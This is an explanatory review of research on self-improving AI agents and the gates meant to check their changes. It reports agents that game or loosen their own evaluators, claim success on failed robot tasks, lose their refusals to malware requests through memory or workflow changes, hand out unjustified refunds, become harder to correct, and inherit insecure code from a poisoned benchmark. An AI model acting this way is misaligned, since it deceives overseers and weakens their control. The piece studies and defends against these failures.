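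The experiment also measures the contribution of human guidance unusually directly. When people rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions for each task, its scores rose from zero to 0.590 and 0.348. Hyperagents used an editable improvement procedure in place of this skilled human work and did slightly better, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. In programming, the editable procedure brought no advantage over the earlier system. Hyperagents raised their score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

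### Did the system learn how to improve?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improvement procedure itself had become better by giving hyperagents from the paper review and robot runs a new task, grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They kept each meta agent fixed while it produced new task agents for 50 iterations, then measured how much the best of these improved on the first.

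The median improvement was zero with the original meta agent and 0.630 with a meta agent and task agent from the earlier runs. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. The meta-agent-only transfer is close to the swap test described earlier, because the old and new procedures started from the same task agent and had the same number of iterations, though not necessarily the same amount of computing. It is good evidence that the procedure itself had improved, and that the improvement was useful beyond the original tasks.

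The transferred meta agents had developed ways to track and learn from earlier results. One had written a tool that recorded scores across versions and calculated whether they were rising. Another kept notes on what had worked. It recorded that a paper reviewer with 63% accuracy was too harsh, that a later one was better balanced but less accurate, and that the next version should combine their strengths. When a subsequent attempt made the reviewer accept 94% of papers, the meta agent noted the overcorrection and rewrote the instructions.

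The advantage almost disappeared over longer runs. After 200 iterations in which the meta agents could also keep changing themselves, hyperagents with the earlier experience reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The earlier experience gave the system a faster start, but there is no clear sign that it raised the level the system could eventually reach. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

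They also kept several things out of the hyperagents' reach, including the language model, the evaluator, the task data and the number of iterations. In the main experiments, they also fixed the rule for choosing parents. They say these limits are meant to keep the system safe, prevent cheating and make results comparable. Keeping the final test tasks away from the agents prevents them from learning the answers, but the researchers point out that an agent could still game the score it receives during the search.

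They also look beyond these experiments and warn that self-improving systems could "evolve far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret", and that safeguards such as sandboxing may become strained or infeasible as the systems grow more capable. They describe the central challenge as a balance between the benefits of such systems and the trust that people are willing to place in them. That description is reasonable, but they don't propose a speed limit or a point at which a person must approve a change, so it gives a developer little help in deciding when to stop.

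According to Pu and colleagues, the certificate experiment described earlier, in which an agent learned to write insecure code from a benchmark, used Hyperagents. A fixed evaluator didn't prevent the insecure code, because the evaluator's own tasks caused the problem.

### When a loop can edit its evaluator

Making the evaluator editable creates a further danger, because a bad change to it affects how every later change is judged. Most other bad changes affect only the part of the system they touch.

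In the earlier illustrative loop with one check at a time, 5% of harmful changes pass the check, so one gets in about twice a year. If the loop made its own check more lenient, so that half of them passed, one would get in about every 17 days. The loop might appear to be doing better, because the lenient check would also pass more of the good changes.

The more lenient evaluator then judges the next proposal to change the evaluator, so each loosening makes another one easier. Scores from before and after the change are also no longer comparable. Pu and colleagues note that a change to the improvement mechanism can invalidate earlier checks. An engineer who wants to know if the latest version is safe may have to retest it from the beginning, with an evaluator that the loop hasn't modified.

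Evaluators may still need to change, because a fixed benchmark stops being informative once agents solve nearly all of it, and agents can learn to exploit quirks that stay the same. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) therefore searches for better evaluators as well as better agents. It puts a new evaluator into use only after testing it against known correct answers that don't depend on any of the evaluators, so the standard for judging evaluators stays fixed even as they change. This works only for tasks that have such answers, and somebody has to supply them.

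Fixing the evaluator doesn't remove the problem entirely either. *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that the limits on certifying changes still apply to searching for changes and testing them if the proposals can adapt to the evaluator. The agent that removed the markers is a simple example of this.

### Robots that wrongly report success

A wrong judgement can do more damage in robotics than in software. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares self-improvement in the two. Software can usually run a test with little time or computing power and return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. A robot has to judge its success from cameras and other sensors, so an automatic check that its gripper has grasped an object can miss whatever the sensors don't register. If the robot learns from that mistake, it will repeat the faulty action,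 and restoring the old software won't repair an object it has broken.

A robot that saves such a check for later use also saves the check's flaws. Suppose the check counts a grasp as successful whenever the gripper closes on something. It may work well with wooden blocks, but then count a grasp as successful when a soft toy slips out a second later. The saved check will keep counting such failures as successes until somebody compares its results with what happened.

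Agents that control robots already make many mistakes of this kind. *RUIBench* (2026) tests how well coding agents can operate robots. Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of the episodes it failed, and Codex did so in 70.9% of its failed episodes. The failures were often visible in the camera images.

Checks on individual movements helped only a little. They can miss a failed task, because a robot can carry out each movement correctly and still put the wrong object in the box. The checks agreed with human judgements on 97.3% of grasps and 80.0% of placements. But when the researchers reported failed movements to the agent, the share of failed episodes that ended in a claim of success fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries reduced it to 75.0% but didn't make the agents succeed more often.

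### A separate judge and what it costs

The usual remedy is to separate the system that proposes changes from the one that judges them. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues consider doing this with a part of the system that agents can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

An agent's own checks aren't enough to catch and fix its errors, even if it runs them faithfully. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work through the command line. The agents checked their finished work 99.5% of the time on average, but many wrong answers passed the check. When a check did expose an error, the agents repaired it in only 49% of cases. Telling an agent to check its work adds little because agents nearly always do so already.

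A separate judge has to run its own tests, which takes computing time, and somebody has to write them. Having AI agents write the tests saves people's time, but those tests reject many good changes. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 36 configurations of agents that write verifiers, programs that check whether a solution is correct. In every configuration, the verifiers were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones.

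*Veritas* (2026) shows how large this loss can be. On 33 command-line tasks, verifiers from nine systems accepted only 30% to 52% of the correct reference solutions, counting a missing verdict as an error. They were much better at catching mistakes, rejecting 63% to 94% of the solutions that the researchers had cut short or corrupted. The Veritas system accepted 45% of the correct solutions and rejected 89% of the damaged ones.

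Suppose a judge with these two rates checked the proposals in the illustrative loop, where 10% are good and 2% are harmful. Out of 100 proposals, it would keep 4.5 good changes and about 0.2 harmful ones. The loop would then keep roughly five harmful changes for every 100 good ones, compared with 20 without the check, but it would also reject more than half of the good changes.

Trying again may not recover them. *VerifierBench* found that most of the wrong rejections it analysed came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task, often because they required something the task didn't. Some had passed the tests run by the agent that wrote them, because it had tried them only on solutions that met the unjustified requirement. In a self-improving system, such a verifier could keep rejecting a legitimate way of solving a problem, so the system would never learn to use it. *VerifierBench*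 therefore recommends testing each condition for acceptance against the task's actual requirements, which adds another check before the loop can begin.

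## What mathematics says about checking an endless series of changes

Small risks add up, which was the argument for demanding a proof before every change. Suppose a gate passes 1% of harmful changes, and its errors are independent. Its chance of stopping all of 100 harmful proposals is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 proposals, the chance is about one in 23,000.

For a loop that relies on tests to run indefinitely, its gate must therefore become stricter over time. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether a gate can do this and still let the system improve.

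### Two conditions for an endless loop

Write δₙ for the gate's false acceptance rate at the nth proposal and TPRₙ for its true positive rate. Scrivens requires two things of a safe self-improving system:

1. Bounded risk: δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite.
2. Unlimited improvement: TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite.

The first sum is the number of harmful changes the gate would let through, on average, if every proposal were harmful. The rates have to shrink towards zero, and they have to do so quickly. Suppose the false acceptance rate at the nth proposal is 1/n, starting with 1/2 at the second. The chance that nothing harmful has passed by the Nth proposal is then 1/N, so it is 1% by the 100th proposal and keeps falling towards zero. If the rate is 1/n² instead, that chance never falls below 50%.

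The second condition rules out gates that are safe only because they reject almost everything. If the true positive rates have a finite sum, the system will almost certainly stop changing eventually. Scrivens prefers an infinite sum to a target such as 1,000 accepted changes because any particular number would be arbitrary.

Both conditions are open to question. The first treats every harmful change as irreversible, but a developer who can find and undo bad changes may be able to tolerate a low, steady rate of them, given the repair time discussed earlier. The second counts safe changes whether or not they improve anything, so a gate could satisfy it by accepting an endless series of harmless but useless edits.

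### Why a stricter gate also blocks safe changes

Scrivens's main theorem is about gates that work as classifiers. Such a gate reduces each proposed change to a few measurements, such as test scores, and accepts or rejects the change on that basis. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The measurements of safe and harmful changes follow two probability distributions that stay the same over time.
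- The distributions overlap, so that harmful changes can produce any range of measurements that safe changes can.
- The false acceptance rate falls at least as fast as c/n^p, for some constant c and some power p greater than 1.

A further technical condition limits how strongly any measurement can indicate that a change is safe. Under these assumptions, every classifier's true positive rates have a finite sum, so a system whose risk is bounded cannot improve without limit.

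The proof uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common a measurement is among safe changes as among harmful ones. Suppose first that this ratio is never higher than 20. Then, whatever measurements the gate accepts, its pass rate for safe changes is at most 20 times its pass rate for harmful ones. A gate that passes one in 1,000 harmful changes can therefore pass at most 2% of safe ones.

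In general the ratio may have no upper limit, but the technical condition makes very high values rare. A standard result called Hölder's inequality then gives

TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

where β lies between 0 and 1, and C is a constant that depends on how different the two distributions are. As an illustration, take a false acceptance rate of 1/n², an exponent β of 0.75 and a C of 1. The true positive rate is then at most 1/n^1.5, which is 3.2% at the tenth proposal and 0.1% at the hundredth. Added up over an endless series, these limits come to only about 2.6. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than three on average, ever. A larger C raises the total but can't make it infinite.

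Requiring several classifiers to all agree before accepting a change doesn't avoid the limit, because the combination is itself a classifier. A gate that learns from its past decisions doesn't avoid it either if its measurements carry no more information than before.

The theorem doesn't cover false acceptance rates that have a finite sum but fall more slowly than the third assumption requires, such as 1/(n × (ln n)²). Scrivens acknowledges that an ideal classifier with such rates may be able to meet both conditions. It can do so when the distributions are bell-shaped. The theorem therefore rules out meeting both conditions only when the risk falls at the faster rates that Scrivens considers relevant in practice. The preprint gives little reason why a designer couldn't choose a slower rate.

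### Shorter runs, better tests and human reviewers

No real loop is endless, so Scrivens also calculates what a classifier can achieve over N proposals when its false acceptance rates add up to a total risk budget B. The best policy spreads this budget evenly. If the two distributions are bell-shaped, the result then depends on their separation, the distance between their averages in standard deviations.

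The table shows how many changes the best possible classifier would accept if every proposal were safe and the budget were 1. The opening example used the same budget and had a 37% chance of stopping every harmful change. Scrivens gives the figures for a separation of 1, and the other two classifier columns use the same formula. The last column assumes a gate that accepts half of the safe changes and no harmful ones.

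| Proposals | Separation 0.09 | Separation 1 | Separation 3 | Error-free gate that accepts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | 9.2 | 75 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 33 | 2,360 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6 | 87 | 39,800 | 500,000 |

The separation matters just as much as the contrast between 87 and 500,000 that Scrivens emphasises. At a separation of 3, the classifier scores a random safe change above a random harmful one 98% of the time. It accepts hundreds of times as many changes over a million proposals as it does at a separation of 1, and in a run of 100 it even beats the error-free gate. At 0.09, it ranks the pair correctly 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Scrivens reports separations between 0.059 and 0.091 in three physical control systems. These are weak evidence of how well engineers can tell safe code changes from harmful ones, which is the number a developer would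 need.

The separation may also change during a run. Suppose the false acceptance rate has to fall as 1/n² while the gate keeps accepting half of the safe changes. The gate then needs a separation of 2.3 at the tenth proposal, 3.7 at the hundredth, 4.8 at the thousandth and 5.6 at the ten-thousandth. A developer whose tests improved at this modest pace would meet both of Scrivens's conditions, because the theorem's first assumption would no longer hold. The separation could also shrink, for example if a more capable system produced harmful changes that were harder to recognise. A test-based gate's long-run prospects therefore depend on whether the tests improve faster than harmful changes become harder to detect.

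Scrivens extends the theorem to distributions that change while remaining about as hard to tell apart, but the appendix with this extension contains a mistake. The argument needs p × β to be greater than 1. Since β = 1 − 1/α, where α is a parameter of the proof, p must be greater than α/(α − 1). The appendix gives the condition as p greater than α. With p = 2 and α = 1.5, the stated condition holds, but the limits on the true positive rates add up to infinity, so they don't prove the result. The mistake doesn't affect the main theorem, but it is a reason to check the details of the preprint. Scrivens is its only author, and most of its experimental evidence is in a companion paper, also by Scrivens.

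The theorem applies to a human reviewer just as it does to software if safe and harmful changes overlap in the information the reviewer sees. To follow the 1/n² schedule, the reviewer would have to miss no more than one in 10,000 harmful changes by the hundredth proposal, but people don't usually become more careful each time they repeat a task. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would require testing the reviewer on about 30,000 known harmful changes without a single miss. Scrivens calculates that the number of labelled examples needed to train an automated classifier for this schedule grows with the fourth power of n.

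But people can do more than accept or reject. A reviewer who is unsure about a change can run a new experiment, ask for a smaller version, or forbid a category of changes. Each of these alters the measurements or the proposals, so the theorem's assumptions no longer hold. These options are a better argument for human guidance than the hope that people, given the same information as a classifier, will make fewer mistakes.

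### Proving a whole region safe

Scrivens also describes a gate that meets both conditions. It starts from a system already shown to be safe and accepts only changes that stay close to that system.

Suppose a robot's controller keeps it at least 10 cm from every obstacle in a fixed list of situations, and engineers can prove that changing the controller's parameters by one unit shifts the robot's path by no more than 50 cm. Any change smaller than 0.2 units moves the path by less than 10 cm, so the robot can't hit an obstacle in any of those situations. In general, if the safety margin is m and the proven sensitivity is L, every change smaller than r = m/L is safe. These changes form a ball of radius r around the original parameters, so the gate only has to measure the distance from the centre.

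This gate has a false acceptance rate of zero. If the system keeps proposing random changes around the centre, the gate accepts the same share of safe ones each time, so its true positive rates sum to infinity.

Scrivens concludes that safety gates should use verification instead of classification, but the two are less distinct than that suggests. The ball gate also makes a yes-or-no decision from a measurement, the distance from the centre. The theorem doesn't apply to it because no harmful change lies inside the ball, so the distributions don't overlap there. A classifier that used the same distance could make the same decisions. The important difference is whether somebody has proved that the measurement separates safe changes from harmful ones.

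That proof requires a safe starting point, a reliable limit on the system's sensitivity, and a list of situations that covers whatever the system will meet. The changes also have to be small. A random change that moves each of d parameters by a similar amount has a total length proportional to √d, so with 100 times as many parameters, each can move only a tenth as far if the change is to fit inside the same ball. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, Scrivens calculates that only about two training steps would fit.

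The ball also limits improvement, because a system can accept endless changes inside it without moving far from where it started. For the system to go further, somebody has to establish a new safe centre, which requires another demanding round of verification. The sum of true positive rates doesn't distinguish accepting changes from making progress.

Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by changing 147,456 adapter weights, which are extra numbers that engineers train while leaving the original model unchanged. A change counted as safe if it did not double the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. All 50 changes tested inside the ball were safe, and Scrivens estimates that the gate would accept 35% of safe changes.

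This is weak evidence for the method. Scrivens estimated the sensitivity from samples instead of proving it. The formula m/L would have given a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, so the test supports the cap more than the formula. The changes inside the ball also had very little effect, always leaving at least 16.26 of the 16.31 points of perplexity in the safety margin. Perplexity is a poor measure of safety, since a model can predict text well and still give dangerous advice.

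### Improvements that undermine learning

An agent that accepts every change that raises its immediate utility can lose the ability to learn reliably. Wang and colleagues analyse this problem in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, earlier titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*.

Reliable learning depends on the learner's capacity, the range of patterns it can fit. There are about a million ways to sort 20 examples into two groups. A learner that can reproduce all of them will fit the 20 examples perfectly even if the labels are random, so its perfect fit gives no reason to trust its answer on the 21st example.

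The usual measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the learner's rules can reproduce every possible labelling. A learner that can only choose a cutoff and label all larger numbers "yes" has a VC dimension of 1. It can label a single number either way, but with two numbers it can't label the smaller one "yes" and the larger one "no". The more capacity a learner has, the more examples it needs before a good fit becomes convincing.

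Wang and colleagues consider an agent that can modify the set of rules it chooses from. They prove that it keeps a guarantee of reliable learning, whatever the data look like, if and only if the set of all rules it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. They also show that an agent can lose the guarantee if its utility function includes a bonus for capacity and it can always find a change that raises its capacity without fitting the current data any worse. Each such change raises its utility, so it accepts them all and its capacity grows without limit.

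The bonus makes this result easier to prove but less realistic, since few designers would reward capacity for its own sake. But an agent that keeps whatever fits its data best could change in a similar way, because more capacity usually allows a better fit.

The proposed remedy is a gate with two requirements. The first is a capacity limit, which the designers set according to how much data they have. The second is that the change must reduce the error on separate validation data by more than chance could explain. Suppose the measured error of any permitted rule may be off by up to 2 percentage points, and the designers want each accepted change to bring a real improvement of at least 1 point. The gate must therefore require a measured improvement of at least 5 points. If the measured error falls from 20% to 15%, the true error was at least 18% before the change and is at most 17% after it.

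This gate avoids the accumulation of risk in the opening example. With enough validation data, the measured error is close to the true error for all permitted rules at once. If designers accept a 5% chance that this fails, that 5% covers the whole run, however many proposals the gate considers. They have to fix the permitted rules and the thresholds before looking at the validation data. Quadrupling the permitted capacity takes roughly four times as many validation examples for the same accuracy.

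This gate does not conflict with Scrivens's theorem, because it accepts only a limited number of changes. If the error starts at 20%, can't go below 5% under any permitted rule, and falls by at least 1 percentage point with each accepted change, the gate can accept at most 15 changes, each a real improvement. This suggests that a system whose performance has a ceiling should not aim for an infinite number of accepted changes.

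The guarantees assume that the training and validation data come from one unchanging source. This is often untrue for a working agent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The guarantees also describe the worst case. Wang and colleagues accept that modern neural networks often learn well despite having far more capacity than this theory recommends. A system that exceeds the capacity limit loses the guarantee but may still learn.

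The experiments give little evidence of how often it would. In the earlier version, a learner that kept expanding its capacity ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for one that used the two-part gate (lower is better). The current version omits the experiments and corrects the theorem, which originally limited the capacity of each set of rules separately. That limit isn't enough, because an agent that can move through endlessly many one-rule sets might be able to reach every possible rule, even though each set has a VC dimension of zero.

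### Whether people can still correct the system

Human corrections are also data that a system has to learn from, so Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) apply the learning limit to safety training in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They call a self-modifying agent teachable if it can still take in new human feedback, rules and goals after any series of changes it is allowed to make. In their view, developers mostly test how a system behaves now and should also test whether they could still correct it later.

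A self-modifying agent could become harder to teach in at least three ways. It could simplify its internal representations until it no longer distinguishes something people care about, such as consent. It could change how it learns, so that task rewards continue to shape its behaviour but corrections have less and less effect. Or it could change how it chooses its modifications, and begin to reject those that would make it easier to correct. Any of these could happen without the agent deliberately resisting people. If corrections tend to lower its score, selection for higher scores will favour versions that respond to them less.

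If an agent has the capacity to fit far more patterns than people can supply corrections for, it may learn each correction as a special case. It would then behave well on the corrected examples but behave as before elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues tested part of this idea on an artificial classification task. They stopped training one model at a fixed limit and let another continue.

| Measure | Stopped at the limit | Trained for longer |
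|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.915 ± 0.005 |
| Gap between test and training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Accuracy gained from a fixed set of corrections | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |

The gap nearly doubled while accuracy hardly changed, as predicted. But the differences are smaller than the reported margins, and neither model modified itself. The experiment illustrates the concern but does not show that self-improving agents become harder to correct.

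The test that Wang and colleagues propose is more useful. Developers would give the system a fixed set of corrections after each round of changes and measure how much the corrections affect its behaviour on new examples. If the effect fell below a set level, the gate would reject the changes. Developers could also reserve some of the model's weights for corrections, so that ordinary training couldn't use them up. Wang and colleagues admit that this would reduce performance somewhat, and compare it to keeping a braking distance between cars.

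The agent must not be able to edit this test or lower the required level, so Wang and colleagues suggest external approval, protected hardware or monitoring software that the agent can't change.

### How much faster directed change can be

All these limits make self-improvement slower or more resource-intensive. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a draft dated 20 November, Lo and Zhao (2026) model how much speed a system gains by directing its own changes.

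Lo and Zhao model a population in which each individual chooses one of two actions. One action succeeds in, say, wet years and the other in dry years. Individuals who choose the wrong action leave no offspring. The population grows fastest in the long run if the share of individuals who prepare for a wet year equals the probability that the year will be wet. Lo and Zhao call the growth lost by any other behaviour "growth regret".

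They then suppose that the climate changes permanently. A few individuals already behave in the new ideal way, while the rest still follow the old pattern. Lo and Zhao compare three ways of adapting:

- In Darwinian evolution, inherited behaviour stays fixed, and the better-adapted individuals gradually outnumber the others.
- In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit what they learned. Each generation closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the ideal behaviour.
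- In agent-directed evolution, each generation first produces several variants of its behaviour, keeps the best one and then learns from there.

To see the difference, suppose that the probability of a wet year rises from 50% to 80%, that learning closes 30% of the distance in each generation, and that a single variant can close at most half of it. Lo and Zhao's formulas then give these long-run speeds:

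| Mechanism | Regret left after each generation | Generations to remove 99% of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 68% | 12 |
| Lamarckian | 49% | 6.5 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 27% | 3.5 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 15% | 2.4 |

Directed change with ten variants is about five times as fast as natural selection here. The advantage is even greater if well-adapted individuals are rare at first. If they start as one in a million, natural selection needs roughly another 70 generations to make them common. The other two mechanisms avoid this delay because everyone can learn.

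The ranking depends on how well individuals learn. In this example, if learning closed less than about 18% of the distance in each generation, Lamarckian evolution would be slower than Darwinian evolution in the long run. Learning improves badly adapted individuals, which also makes them harder for natural selection to replace.

Extra variants bring diminishing returns. Even with an unlimited number, the agent-directed population in the example would need 2.2 generations, hardly fewer than with ten. Testing ten variants at a time takes about 24 evaluations to remove 99% of the regret, while testing one at a time takes three or four. As with the parallel checks in the earlier illustrative loop, testing more variants at a time saves time only if there is enough capacity to evaluate them all at once.

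These speeds assume that every variant is a step in the right direction and that the evaluator always picks the best one. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The population then approaches that target, and producing more variants only gets it there sooner. In the example, if the evaluator favoured preparing for wet years 40% of the time instead of 80%, the searching population would end up with about 1.7 times as much regret as it had when the climate changed, although its measured performance would keep improving. Natural selection could eventually correct this, because it acts on real results, but Lo and Zhao warn that this may be slow.

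Even with the right target, an evaluator that makes occasional mistakes is more likely to make one when it checks more variants. If each of ten variants independently has a 1% chance of fooling it, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%. To bring that down to 1%, the chance for each variant would have to fall to about 0.1%.

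## Agents that lose safe behaviour while learning from their own work

An agent can become less safe while getting better at its job, even if nobody attacks it and it doesn't cheat on its tests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this misevolution. It compares agents before and after they learn from ordinary work, such as fixing software or using a computer. The agents learn by changing one of four things: their language model's weights, their memory of past tasks, their tools, or their workflow (the steps that produce an answer).

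### Four ways of learning

The table gives one or two main results for each way of learning. The malware figures come from RedCode-Gen, a benchmark of 160 requests for malicious code, which a safe agent should refuse.

| What changed | System and model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Malware requests refused | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | SEAgent, UI-TARS-7B-DPO | Risky tasks completed unsafely | 39.5% | 55.3% |
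| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Tools | Simple agent, average of eight models | Tool reuse judged unsafe | Not measured | 65.5% |

In Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems, tries to solve them and trains on the results. Shao and colleagues tested four Qwen2.5 models that had trained this way, and all four had become less safe on every benchmark used. On HarmBench, which has 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by between 4.5 and 7.8 percentage points. The smallest of these falls could be chance, but there were also falls of 5.7 to 9.4 points on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000 requests. These are small models from 2024, and the two tested on malware requests refused only about a third of those requests even before this training.

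SEAgent trains on increasingly difficult computer tasks that it sets itself, and it completed more unsafe tasks after this training. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, since a more capable agent completes more tasks, including harmful ones. But GPT-4o, which judged the agent's intentions, also rated more of them unsafe in most categories. SEAgent had previously refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but it did neither after the training. In one test, it agreed to insert a horrific picture into a normal video to frighten people on social media.

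The memory result is more surprising, because the weights stayed the same and the model had refused almost every malware request at first. SE-Agent worked on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified over three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. When Shao and colleagues put these notes in its prompt, it refused only about half the requests and produced the malware for 20.6% of them, up from 0.6%. However, the new prompt also encouraged the agent to use its notes to complete the current task. That encouragement might lower the refusal rate by itself, so the notes may not account for the whole drop.

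AFlow searched for the workflow that solved the most programming problems. After 20 rounds, the best one asked the model for three answers and selected one, which gave the model three chances to comply with a harmful request. If each attempt independently refused 36.3% of malware requests, and the selection step always preferred an answer to a refusal, the workflow would refuse 0.363³, or 4.8%, of them. The measured rate was 5.6%. Attempts by the same model usually resemble each other, so there may be other causes too, but the selection step did favour detailed answers over safer ones.

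To test how agents reuse their own tools, the researchers gave them 25 pairs of tasks. An agent might first build a tool to unpack an archive, and then have to unpack another archive that could overwrite system files. The unsafe rate ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. This isn't a before-and-after comparison, and an agent that wrote new code for the second task might make the same mistakes. One example does show how reuse can add a risk. An agent built a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

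In another test, researchers planted malicious code in public software projects and had agents turn the projects into tools. The best model refused only 7.28% of these projects. That figure probably overstates the weakness, because the researchers instructed the agents to rely mainly on each project's description rather than its code.

### A service agent that learned to give refunds

Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer service department. One language model plays a customer with a problem or a question. A second, the service agent, chooses an action, such as explaining a policy, arranging an exchange or giving a refund, and writes a reply. A third rates the reply. The rating goes into the agent's memory, and the next customer arrives. Before each choice, the agent sees how often each action has succeeded. Its instructions are to put customer satisfaction first, but also to balance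 customers' needs with company policy.

The simulation ran for 100 rounds, with ten test questions after every ten rounds. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-72B, behaved well until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had given a refund for an unreasonable request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then came to prefer refunds regardless of what the customer asked for.

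A single high rating can lead an agent to abandon a safe behaviour. Suppose an agent explains to 20 customers why they aren't entitled to a refund, and 14 of them are satisfied, a success rate of 70%. It then gives one such customer a refund, and the customer is delighted, so refunds have a success rate of 100%. If the agent chooses the action with the best record, it will now refund every such customer. Each refund earns another high rating, so the agent never collects evidence against refunds.

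With 100 such customers a day and an average refund of $40, the employer loses $4,000 a day. But their satisfaction rises from 70% to 100%, so a manager who looks only at the ratings will think the agent has improved.

The employer could prevent this by counting a refund as a success only if company policy allows it. The first unjustified refund would then give refunds a record of zero successes in one attempt, and the agent would go back to explanations. People would have to write the policy and make sure the ratings followed it, but they wouldn't need to approve every reply.

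In a more controlled experiment, the researchers wrote the memories by hand. They gave seven models 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with three past successes and three past failures. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the employer in 71.8% of cases, compared with none when they had no memories. In one medical case, a person had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded by reassuring them and advising them to breathe deeply. The experiment shows that models follow a misleading record, but because the researchers wrote the records, it doesn't show how often agents would produce such records themselves.

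### Why caution disappears

These agents' learning loops rewarded success at ordinary tasks, which give an agent no reason to refuse. Refusing therefore earned no reward, and the loops did not protect the ability to refuse when other changes weakened it. The agents did not need a hidden goal to lose safe behaviour in this way. This differs from the loss of reliable learning discussed in the previous section, because the service agent learned reliably, but from ratings that left out the employer's interests.

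Shao and colleagues hypothesise three causes: developers usually add safety training late, so it is shallow and easily lost; agents trust their own experience too much; and repeated feedback strengthens agents' focus on reaching the goal. The memory experiments most directly support the second hypothesis, because the agents' behaviour changed while the weights stayed fixed.

Memory systems can make the problem worse if they keep entries according to how much they help with tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that such systems gradually lose the entries that record safety constraints. A note such as "don't delete files without asking" seldom helps an agent finish faster, and once it is gone, later versions of the agent have no record of the rule.

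The loss can also persist when every memory comes from harmless work. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents in simulated households and on the web. In the household tests, harmful requests began to succeed much more often early in learning, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety declined further. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that changes to an agent's weights, memory, skills or workflows can also make it worse at tasks it had already mastered.

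How quickly safety declines affects what kind of check can detect the loss. When Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero for 200 steps and tested it every ten, safety fell gradually. If a model loses 7 points on HarmBench over 20 such checks, it loses an average of 0.35 points per check, which is one or two more unsafe answers out of 400. A gate that compares each version only with the one before it will probably accept them all, whereas comparing the last version with the original would reveal all 28 additional unsafe answers. The service agent's behaviour, by contrast, changed so suddenly that any comparison would have caught it if somebody had run the test soon enough.

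### Later studies and newer models

Most of the models in the original study are now old. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and even the strongest models, such as GPT-5, date from 2025. When Pu and colleagues reviewed the field in late 2026, they still cited the study as evidence of safety losses through all four kinds of change.

Other researchers have re-examined parts of this work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested memory and tools again, using agents that store highly rated interactions and retrieve them for similar tasks. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that agents gave unsafe responses much less often when they answered without a memory shaped by earlier use. It found a similar pattern of risks with a second, more realistic memory system.

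Pu and colleagues describe two more benchmarks. In SEABench, changes to agents' scaffolds improved task performance but led to safety failures later. PASB tests personal assistants that remember what users claim. Assistants that stored such claims were more likely to flatter users by agreeing with them, even in a new conversation.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, is one of the newer models to show an inherited flaw, in the certificate experiment described earlier (*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno, 2026). Roesner and Kohno ran Hyperagents for five generations at a time, twice on the contaminated benchmark and twice on a clean one. On ten new tasks, both agents from the contaminated runs consistently wrote insecure code, while those from the clean runs wrote safe code, so the flaw did not come from the model itself. The attack was deliberate, but skipping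 certificate checks was a correct solution to the benchmark's tasks, so a badly chosen benchmark could cause the same problem by accident.

It is still unclear how large these losses would be in the leading models of late 2026. Stronger models may resist misleading memories better, but capability alone doesn't guarantee this. In the experiment with hand-written memories, GPT-5 had the lowest rate of unsafe choices and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a leading model at the time, had the highest.

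### Lessons that outlast their source

An agent that has learned something harmful may keep it after the cause is gone, because good training examples don't remove a bad habit unless it lowers the score. According to Pu and colleagues, the instruction to skip certificate checks disappeared only in a run on a benchmark that explicitly penalised the insecure code, not in a run on the clean benchmark. This makes sense, because an agent that skips the checks does just as well on clean tasks as one that performs them.

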